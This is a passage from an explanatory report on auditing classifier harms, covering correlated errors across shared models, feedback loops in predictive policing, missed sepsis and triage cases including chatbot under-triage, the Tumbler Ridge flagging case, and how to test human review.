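Somebody sent Dana's label to the debt collector and the housing office. But several organisations can make the same mistake about Dana without sharing labels, if they use the same model or models built from similar data. Errors that affect the same people or happen at the same time are called correlated errors. A count of false positives doesn't reveal them, because the total is the same whether ten people suffer one error each or one person suffers ten.

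### Ten rejections for one person

Suppose 10,000 honest people each apply to ten organisations, and each organisation wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. That makes 10,000 wrong rejections in total. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten organisations reject a given person is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model on the same data, they all reject the same 1,000 people.

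| Wrong rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all ten share one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,487 | 9,000 |
| 1 or 2 | 5,811 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 686 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 16 | 0 |
| All 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Which column is worse depends on how the harm grows with each rejection. Someone can go elsewhere if one bank turns them away, but they have no account if every bank does, so the shared model is much more dangerous for bank accounts. A fraud finding that appears in every background check is different, because one such finding is enough to lose somebody a job. In that case, independent errors would hurt about 6,500 people and the shared model only 1,000.

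Errors can also repeat within one organisation. Dana's agency scores every claim each month and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. If each month's errors were independent of the last, 46 percent of honest claimants would receive at least one wrong flag in a year. If the errors come from something lasting, such as irregular earnings, the same 5 percent of honest claimants could be wrongly flagged in all twelve months. Most real systems probably fall in between. The agency can check where its own system falls, with little work, by counting how many people its officers have cleared more than once.

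### How often different models fail the same people

Ten organisations rarely all use the same model, so the practical question is how similar different models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened about 60 percent of the time, when random guessing would have produced 33 percent. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent.

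Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several vendors therefore gives less protection than one might expect, and the protection may shrink as models improve. Some of the agreement could come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

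The 60 percent figure doesn't apply directly to classifiers with only two labels. If two such classifiers are both wrong about Dana, they must have given her the same label, because only one label is wrong. An assessor needs to know how often they are wrong about the same people.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how much different models fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each misclassify 10 percent of people and their errors are independent, both should misclassify the same 1 percent. If both misclassify the same 4 percent instead, the ratio is 4.

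They used the measure to test whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people. They compared sets of models trained on one shared sample of people with sets in which each model was trained on a separate sample from the same population. The error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared a sample generally had a higher ratio, which an organisation that checked only accuracy would have missed. In census data, the failures also fell on the same individuals more than on the same racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every system fails.

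Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models that shared one failed the same people less than models trained from scratch. An assessor should run the same cases, with known answers, through each classifier and calculate the ratio, because a list of suppliers isn't enough to establish whether the classifiers fail the same people.

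### Two tests in simulated hiring

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. With a mix of 20 different models, about 20 percent received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 percent would have received none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

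*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly available models, each in a base version trained mainly to predict text and a post-trained version trained further to be more useful. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates to call for an interview. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Base models excluded 5.6 percent of candidates and post-trained models excluded 17.3 percent. Choosing by coin toss would have excluded about 0.2 percent.

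These exclusions may be correct. Post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications, which accounted for most of the additional agreement, and every model should prefer a well-matched candidate to a badly matched one. But post-trained models also excluded 20.1 percent of candidates aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5 percent of those aged 22 to 35. That difference is harder to justify, because the researchers gave otherwise identical candidates different graduation dates.

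There is strong evidence that models agree, but weaker evidence that they wrongly exclude the same people. Both hiring tests were simulations, and employers may combine a model's choice with interviews, referrals and their own preferences. Human employers' decisions are also correlated, though their biases vary. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant could therefore avoid much of that bias by applying to other firms, but this is harder if those firms use models that share it.

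### Jobs are limited, but bans are not

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives a good reply to the worry about hiring by pointing out that a shared model doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply to 90 firms with one vacancy each, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one model or ninety. Rejection by the first firm doesn't mean rejection by all of them, because that firm hires the top candidate, who then leaves the pool, and the runner-up is first in line at the next firm.

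A shared model may change who those ten people are. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that it isn't clearly more likely to shut out a whole social group, because that depends on how biased the available models are. They concede that a shared model would exclude more people if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, since the number of jobs would then depend on the models.

Fraud flags and bans usually work this way. Dana's agency flags every claim above its threshold, and a platform bans every account that its classifier rates as bad enough. When one platform clears a user, no other platform has to ban someone else to keep the total the same. The reply therefore doesn't apply to them, and ten platforms that share a model could all ban the same innocent person.

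Some agencies do have a quota, because they have only enough staff for a certain number of investigations. A quota limits the total number of investigations, but it doesn't prevent several agencies from choosing the same person. Suppose ten agencies can each investigate 100 people out of 100,000. They would investigate almost 1,000 different people if their models were independent, but if they shared one model, all ten would investigate the same 100 people.

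Job applicants are protected because each person can take only one job, which leaves the other jobs open to other applicants. The résumé test by Kim and colleagues had no such limit on interviews. Each firm had a fixed number to give, but an applicant could receive several, and many received none. Hedden and Raghavan accept the same point about film awards, since every jury can choose the same actor.

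A shared model also has an advantage, because discrimination is easier to find and remove when one model produces all the decisions than when it results from ninety models interacting. If someone repairs the shared model, the repair can help everybody at once.

### A wrong entry in Meta's image bank

Platforms keep banks of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules, so that software can recognize copies. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. The software removed it sixteen months later. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, found in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of content linked to criminal organizations, although it broke none of Meta's rules.

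The software removed other copies too. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal because a reviewer wrongly decided that the cartoon broke a different rule.

Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this bank, but that gives little protection if both misread a picture in the same way. The company also had software that looked for images with many successful appeals. The software alerted Meta's engineers around the time the company removed the user's post, but a month later Meta had still not reviewed the image and taken it out of the bank. Meta acted only after the Board selected the case. It then restored the remaining posts and reversed any penalties on the users' accounts.

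The public can't tell how large the error was, because Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure. The 215 appeals are a minimum, since many people never appeal.

Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that stops action on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, until someone has reviewed them again. Some teams already used it, and Meta expected more to adopt it. A limit of five successful appeals might have saved most of the other 205 people from having to appeal. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates could cause confusion without more context.

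Dana's agency could use the same method. It should record which rule, data source or model version produced each wrong flag, and pause any that has led to several successful appeals. An agency that handles every appeal separately could correct hundreds of cases without noticing that they all have the same cause.

### A bad data file at Cloudflare

The cartoon affected only people who had posted it, but a fault in a file that every decision depends on can affect everyone at once. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its products is a classifier that scores how likely each request for a web page is to come from a bot. Website owners can use the scores to decide which bots to block.

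On 18 November 2025, this product caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the classifier relies on a file of features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. The company replaced this file across its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to new bots. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's newer traffic software had a limit of 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded it.

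Websites returned error pages for about three hours. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. Finding the cause took longer because the database at first produced both good and bad files. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack.

Most of this damage came from the crash, not from wrong labels. Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as an obvious bot. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those that didn't use it in their rules were unaffected. A test of the classifier the day before could have shown an excellent error rate, but an average from ordinary days doesn't show how many people a fault in a shared file could affect.

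By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished a series of repairs. It now releases most changes of this kind gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. If the classifier can't read a new file, it uses the previous one. If that is also missing, traffic continues without a bot score.

Dana's agency has to make the same choice about what happens when its classifier fails. If it pays claims without a score until the classifier is working again, it will miss some fraud, but a broken file won't stop thousands of people's rent money. It should also try each new version on a small share of claims first and watch what percentage it flags, since a jump to 100 percent would be obvious.

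### How patrols create their own evidence

The mistakes described so far repeat without changing the classifier. In a feedback loop, a classifier's labels affect the data it later uses. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. In one, the decision changes the person. For example, Dana loses a payment, falls behind on the rent and has to move, and the new address raises Dana's next score. In another, the classifier's earlier predictions determine which cases people examine, and those cases become its new training data.

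Errors that reinforce themselves are easiest to see in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes them using an urn of colored balls. The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same color.

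Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The officer should spend equal time in each, but the urn doesn't reliably produce that result. If it starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split between the districts is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in A to nearly all in B. A few lucky finds in the first weeks can therefore affect where the officer goes for years.

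Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52 percent of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead approaches 100 percent. If the first 1,000 visits are split evenly, they add about 50 crimes to A's record and 55 to B's. B then receives slightly more than half of the patrols, so its record grows even faster than A's. The gap keeps widening although neither crime rate has changed.

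This can take a very long time. In percentage terms, B's record grows only 1.1 times as fast as A's. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes and every record is kept, the police would have to record roughly 14,000 more crimes in total before B received 60 percent of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when the crime rates differ more or when the software drops old records.

Real software discards old data. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol, a commercial system's method, on only the latest 180 days of data. In a simulation of the urn using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, they gave each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. Based on those estimates, 56.7 percent of patrols should have gone to the district with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the district with the second most. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the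 first district.

### When other people's reports weaken the loop

In these examples, the only recorded crimes are the ones officers discover. But residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers are. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54 percent of the patrols, close to the correct 52. For the two Oakland districts, it gives about 60 percent instead of 56.7.

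That error is modest, so the most alarming version of the result applies mainly to offenses that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession. However, reports may not reflect true crime rates, because people in some areas are less willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues also found that PredPol's own method still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback when they gave it both kinds of data.

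Benefit fraud is probably closer to the worst case than most policing. Some people report a neighbor or a former partner, but most mistakes on a claim form go unnoticed unless an officer checks it. Dana's agency therefore learns mainly from claims it has already chosen to investigate.

### Correcting the records

The loop starts because the software treats the number of recorded crimes as a crime rate. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. Each time an officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball from the urn and record the crime only if that ball differs in color from the first. The rule discards a larger share of the discoveries in districts that receive more patrols.

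Suppose that A and B both have a crime rate of 10 percent, but A has been receiving 90 percent of the patrols.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of those crimes kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes added to the record | 9 | 9 |

With this correction, the software receives equal numbers of discoveries from two districts with equal crime. In the Oakland simulation, it brought patrols close to the right proportions. Ensign and colleagues don't apply it to residents' reports, because those don't depend on where the officer went. Another method wastes less data by keeping every discovery but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled places.

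Both methods depend on officers finding crimes at the true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more thoroughly in A than in B, the records will still make A look worse. Neither method helps with a district that no officer visits, because there are no discoveries to keep or reweight.

### Claims that nobody investigates

Dana's agency has a similar blank for every claim that its officers didn't investigate. If engineers label those claims honest when they train the next model, it will learn to treat certain claims as safe merely because nobody checked them. If they leave those claims out, it will learn only from the kinds of people the old model flagged.

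Dividing the number of ineligible claims by the number of investigations is much better than using raw counts, but it doesn't make up for missing data. Suppose 15 percent of claims from seasonal workers and 10 percent of claims from people who have recently moved are ineligible. If officers check ten claims from each group, there is about a one-in-five chance that they find no ineligible claims from seasonal workers.

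If they find even one ineligible claim among the movers, and afterward always check the group with the higher rate, they will never check a seasonal worker again, because the movers' rate may fall but can't reach zero. The movers would face every later investigation because of ten early checks. Hedden and Raghavan describe the same problem in hiring and online recommendations, where software that always chooses whatever has done best so far can abandon the better option after an unlucky start.

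### Random checks

The remedy is to investigate some claims at random, whatever their score. Every claim then has a known chance of being checked, and no group disappears from the records. If 2 percent of all claims are ineligible, 1,000 random checks will find about 20, which is enough to estimate the base rate at roughly 1 to 3 percent. DWP adds randomly chosen requests to the queue for its Advances model, and these could serve the same purpose.

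Small differences between groups are expensive to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent, an agency would need about 15,000 random checks in each group, which few agencies could afford. An agency that can't tell whether two groups differ has little reason to investigate one more than the other.

The agency should mark these cases in its data so that engineers can analyze them separately. Almost everyone it checks at random is honest, so a check meant to measure harm would cause harm if it stopped their payments. The agency should keep paying people while it checks them.

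More sophisticated methods favor the options the software has the least data on. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring at a large American company in which such a method selected a more diverse set of candidates than software that picked the highest scores. Those candidates were selected for interviews, which are an opportunity. Used on benefit claims, the same method would burden small minorities with extra fraud investigations because the agency had little data about them. Giving everyone an equal chance of a random check is fairer, even though the agency may learn more slowly.

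### How much evidence comes from real cities

The urn result is a mathematical proof, so a loop can certainly run away under its assumptions. How often this happens in practice is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from simulations.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), one of the most recent studies, uses crime data from Baltimore. Feedback tended to concentrate the simulated police in certain places. Black neighborhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations, but this varied with the type of crime and the algorithm. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than sending officers to existing hotspots, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. A city that judged the software only by its first months might therefore adopt it without seeing how much its bias would grow.

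*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias, depending on the kind of loop. For example, if the police visit a wrongly suspected area and the software learns from the visits that found nothing, its estimate of crime there should fall. The urn can't make this correction because it records only successes.

There is some evidence from software that police forces have used. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation of American predictive policing by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighborhoods that were not predominantly white. This serious disparity doesn't establish that there was a loop, since software trained once on biased records could produce the same pattern. Establishing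 a loop would require evidence that earlier patrols widened the gap. Real police chiefs also have to answer emergency calls from everywhere, so patrols are unlikely to concentrate entirely in one district as they do in the urn model. A weaker loop could still do damage and would be harder to notice.

Dana's agency can check its own data for a feedback loop. Before and after each retraining, it should compare every group's share of the wrong flags with its share of the honest claims in the random sample. Suppose self-employed people make up 20 percent of the honest claims in both years, but their share of the wrong flags rises from 25 to 40 percent. The new model's errors are more concentrated on them, and the agency should return to the old model while it finds out whether its investigations are the cause.

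## Accounting for the people a classifier misses

People rarely find out that a classifier missed them, so an assessor can't count false negatives from complaints. Someone whose payment stops will notice and can complain, but a patient whom triage software wrongly rates as routine knows only that the wait is long. If that patient dies of an infection two days later, the death certificate will list the infection but not the software's rating, and nobody will appeal the rating.

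False negatives are also harder to limit. Dana's agency can cap the number of payments its software holds each week, but it can't cap misses. The cap can also cause misses, because once the software reaches it, further fraudulent requests get through. At worst, a classifier misses everybody it is meant to find. The harm then depends on what happens to the people it doesn't flag, and is small if staff still handle their cases as usual, as with DWP's scanned letters.

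### How a "not urgent" label lengthens the wait

In triage, missing an urgent case can leave the patient worse off than if nobody had sorted the queue. Suppose an emergency department treats four patients an hour, and someone with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, arrives when eight routine patients are waiting. If the department treated people in order of arrival, the patient with sepsis would wait two hours.

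If triage software wrongly rates an urgent patient as routine, that patient waits behind everyone rated urgent. In a department that sees four patients an hour, three urgent arrivals an hour leave one place for the routine queue, so a patient who is eighth in that queue waits eight hours. If the software also wrongly rates other people as urgent, raising urgent arrivals to 3.5 an hour, the wait becomes 16 hours. False alarms therefore make each miss more dangerous. Nurses can limit the damage by rechecking people in the waiting room, and an assessor should find out how often they do.

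### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

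Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model flagged 843 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33 percent. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so its precision was 12 percent, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Doctors often recognized the disease themselves, so some of the 1,709 patients the classifier missed were still treated. For the same reason, many of its correct flags added little. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

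Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the university's team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. An assessor given a miss rate should ask who decided which patients counted as cases.

Too many false alerts can also lead to more misses. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the university paused the model's alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many. The alerts couldn't help any patient during the pause.

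Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The original had used antibiotics as a predictor, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. The new version addressed such problems, and hospitals can adjust it using data on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of cases, the new version's precision was 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

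That is a clear improvement, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original.

The 60 percent figure excludes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of their first hour, because the new version can't score people reliably that early without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught only about 42 percent of cases there.

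The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. It therefore counted patients whose sepsis nobody noticed as not having it. Those are the worst misses, and a study that defines cases by their treatment can't find them.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose that 400 of a hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis and that each alert takes 15 minutes of staff time. Suppose also that doctors promptly recognize half of the cases the model misses, and that one in ten of the other missed patients dies because of the delay. These figures are invented, but the middle threshold performs about as well as Epic's new version.

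| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Staff hours | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | 240 | 480 | 160 | 12 |
| Middle | 240 | 160 | 1,152 | 348 | 8 |
| Low | 320 | 80 | 2,880 | 800 | 4 |

If staff act on every alert, the low threshold looks best. It takes 452 more hours of work than the middle one and saves four more lives. Most hospitals would probably accept 113 hours of work for each additional life saved.

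But nine out of ten alerts at the low threshold are false, and people who hear that many false alarms tend to start ignoring them (alarm fatigue). Suppose staff act on 95 percent of alerts at the high threshold, 90 percent at the middle one and 60 percent at the low one. About 12 people would then die at the high threshold, 9 at the middle one and 10 at the low one. The low threshold would save more lives than the middle one only if staff acted on more than about two-thirds of its alerts. A hospital should measure how often staff act on alerts both before and after it lowers a threshold.

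### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Epic's original model missed people because it predicted sepsis poorly, but a classifier can also miss people when it accurately predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The score predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

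At the hospital studied, the program automatically considered patients in the top 3 percent of scores. At that threshold, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, so the software rated Black patients as less needy. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of this group from 18 to 47 percent.

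Nobody had refused these patients anything, so they had nothing to appeal. Comparing the score with later costs would not have revealed the problem either, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. This result came from a test on patient records, so it doesn't show how many more patients received care.

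### Hospital triage since 2025

Some newer systems miss fewer seriously ill patients than nurses do. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested a language model that looks up Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases before it rates a patient. They judged severity partly by what later happened to the patients, which is better than only comparing the model's ratings with a nurse's. Of 130 seriously ill patients, the system identified 124 and the nurses identified 117.

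The system therefore missed 4.6 percent of them, compared with the nurses' 10 percent, without raising more false alarms. This is encouraging, but the difference is only seven patients at one hospital, and Wong and Wong were testing their own system.

A machine-learning model also did better than nurses at predicting which emergency patients would need admission. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, as summarized by the medical reference service Epocrates, the model caught 70.8 percent of admissions and the nurses caught 64.8 percent.

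General-purpose models have done less well. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The models mostly rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had, but ChatGPT-5 Instant predicted fewer than a quarter of the admissions. Nobody followed up the patients to see who was right, so a model that correctly disagreed with a physician would have counted as wrong.

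Average scores can hide misses among the sickest patients. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), each of the five models came within one level of the human rating on a five-level scale in more than 82 percent of cases, but an error of one level could be fatal for someone who needs resuscitation. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five, put only 1.6 percent of cases in the most urgent category, which should have contained 16.8 percent.

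Most tests also give the model a finished record, whereas a triage nurse learns the facts one answer at a time. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate patients at several points during a conversation with a nurse. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929. The models kept relying on the patient's opening complaint when later answers should have changed the rating. A language model wrote most of the conversations, so real ones might give different results.

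### Chatbots that advise patients directly

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public medical advice, in January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Mount Sinai researchers reported that it rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were, a figure based on only two illnesses.

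For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 case descriptions and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race or access to care. Only four descriptions were unambiguous emergencies, two of an asthma attack and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions of these four, 28 of them about asthma. In another test, of four textbook emergencies including stroke and meningitis, it missed none of 128. The tool seems to recognize obvious emergencies but can miss ones that are still developing.

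ChatGPT Health also has an alert that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. In one test case, the patient had identified a suicide method. The alert appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory results and vital signs. Assessors can look for this kind of miss by adding irrelevant information to cases that a classifier handles correctly.

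The answer format a test requires also affects the measured rate of under-triage. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergencies. The models under-triaged 17 percent of the time when they had to use the original answer format, 50 percent when they could reply freely to a message in a patient's style, and 21 percent when they had to answer that same message with one letter.

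All the free replies that counted as misses told the patient to get care the same day instead of going straight to an emergency department. Whether this advice is dangerous depends on the illness and on how quickly the patient can see a doctor.

Psychiatric emergencies produced fewer misses. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent, and 97 percent of all their errors were overly cautious. But they reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so rechecking only low-confidence answers would have found none of them. Each message also contained all the relevant facts, which a person in a crisis may not provide.

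*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17.2 percent and no reports of serious harm caused by AI triage. The absence of reports is only somewhat reassuring, because someone has to connect a late diagnosis with the earlier advice before they can report the harm.

### The account OpenAI flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

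People sometimes decide that a flagged case isn't serious enough to act on. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence but had not alerted the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian.

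OpenAI said after the attack that it had banned the account in June 2025. It had considered contacting the police but had not seen the credible and imminent risk of serious harm that its policy required.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It also alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that a warning could have prevented it. The claim about prevention will be hard to settle because it depends on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the shooting.

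The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of not delivering safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting have filed 30 lawsuits of their own, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for them because it walked away from mediation.

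A test of the flagging system alone would count this case as a success. The case met the threshold for flagging an account but not the much higher one for telling the police. Lowering the second threshold would also harm people, like the father whom police investigated over a medical photograph. To judge whether OpenAI set that threshold sensibly, we would need to know how many other users had similar conversations and how many of them went on to hurt someone. Without those numbers, the outcome makes the decision not to tell the police look more obviously wrong than it may have been at the time.

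### How to find the misses

Random checks can show Dana's agency its base rate, and they are also the most direct way to find misses. In the sepsis example, the middle threshold leaves 8,608 patients without an alert, and 160 of them have sepsis. If doctors thoroughly review 500 of those patients, chosen at random, they can expect to find about nine missed cases. Nine cases would give the hospital only a rough estimate of how many patients it had missed in all, between about 70 and 290.

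A classifier may have missed people even if a review finds no misses. If doctors review 300 unflagged patients and find no sepsis, up to about 1 percent of all the unflagged patients, or 86 people, could still have it.

The hospital can learn more from the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of patients who scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. It should still review some patients with the lowest scores, because staff are least likely to check them again. If doctors review one in 50 of these patients, each miss they find represents about 50 misses in that group. The doctors should not see the scores while they decide who was ill.

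They also need evidence that doesn't depend on someone having noticed the illness at the time. The hospital can link its records to later deaths, intensive care admissions and emergency visits, including those at other hospitals, since a patient sent home may die there or go to a different hospital. It should choose the follow-up periods in advance, perhaps 7 and 30 days. A doctor then has to judge whether each bad outcome was connected to the original visit, because some patients will have fallen ill with something new.

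Later outcomes are less useful for checking whether a flag was correct. A flagged patient who gets antibiotics quickly may never become seriously ill, so a correct flag can look like a false alarm.

Random samples don't work for very rare events. If one account in a million belongs to a future attacker, a review of 10,000 accounts will almost certainly find none and will invade the privacy of thousands of people. An assessor can instead start from known attacks and look up what label each attacker's account had, who reviewed it and why they closed the case. The assessor should compare these cases with similar ones in which nothing happened, since almost any warning seems obvious after an attack.

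Dana's agency could find many of its misses by telephone. Suppose it also uses a classifier to decide which requests for an advance are urgent. Two weeks after the classifier labels requests "routine", staff could call 200 randomly chosen people who made them and ask whether they had missed rent or gone without food. Staff should write to or visit those who don't answer, because people who have lost a phone or a home are among the most likely to have needed the money urgently.

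## Testing whether human review limits the harm

When a classifier flags someone, a person often reviews the case before any final action, and much of the containment claim depends on what that person does. At Dana's agency, an officer is supposed to recognize that Dana's claim is honest and clear it. In the EU, human review of a system's output doesn't lower the system's risk class, and in Michigan, reviewers reversed 47.5 percent of the MiDAS findings they checked that had involved staff. An assessor therefore has to measure how many wrong labels human reviewers catch.

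### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time, information that didn't come from the classifier, the authority to overrule it, and no penalty for doing so. The agency can check each of these from its own records.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case in the software's logs, compared with how long a careful review takes | Officers finish most cases in a fraction of that time |
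| Independent information | Share of reviews in which the officer opened an original document or contacted the claimant | Officers usually see only the score and a summary |
| Authority | Share of officers' overrides that take effect, and how soon | A manager must approve each one |
| No penalty | Targets, appraisals and workloads of officers who often overrule the label | Confirming a label takes one click and clearing it takes a form |

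Whether reviewers have enough time is the easiest thing to check. In the earlier example, the agency flagged 67,000 claims. If a careful review takes 30 minutes and an officer works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs about 21 officers to review them all within a year. Five officers would have about seven minutes per claim.

The override rate is the share of flags that reviewers reject. The agency's precision was 27 percent, so careful officers should reject about 73 percent of its flags. If they reject only 5 percent, they have confirmed at least 45,000 wrong flags. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software development, similarly argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work.

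A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good. Officers who cleared 73 percent of the claims at random would have the right override rate but would still wrongly confirm about 13,000 honest people as fraudulent.

### Planting wrong labels

The best test is to put cases with known answers into the officers' normal queue. The agency could build 50 dummy claims from honest claims it has already closed, change the identifying details and label them all "review". It should add some dummy claims that are ineligible, so that an officer who clears everything also fails. Officers should know that the agency runs such tests but not which claims are dummies.

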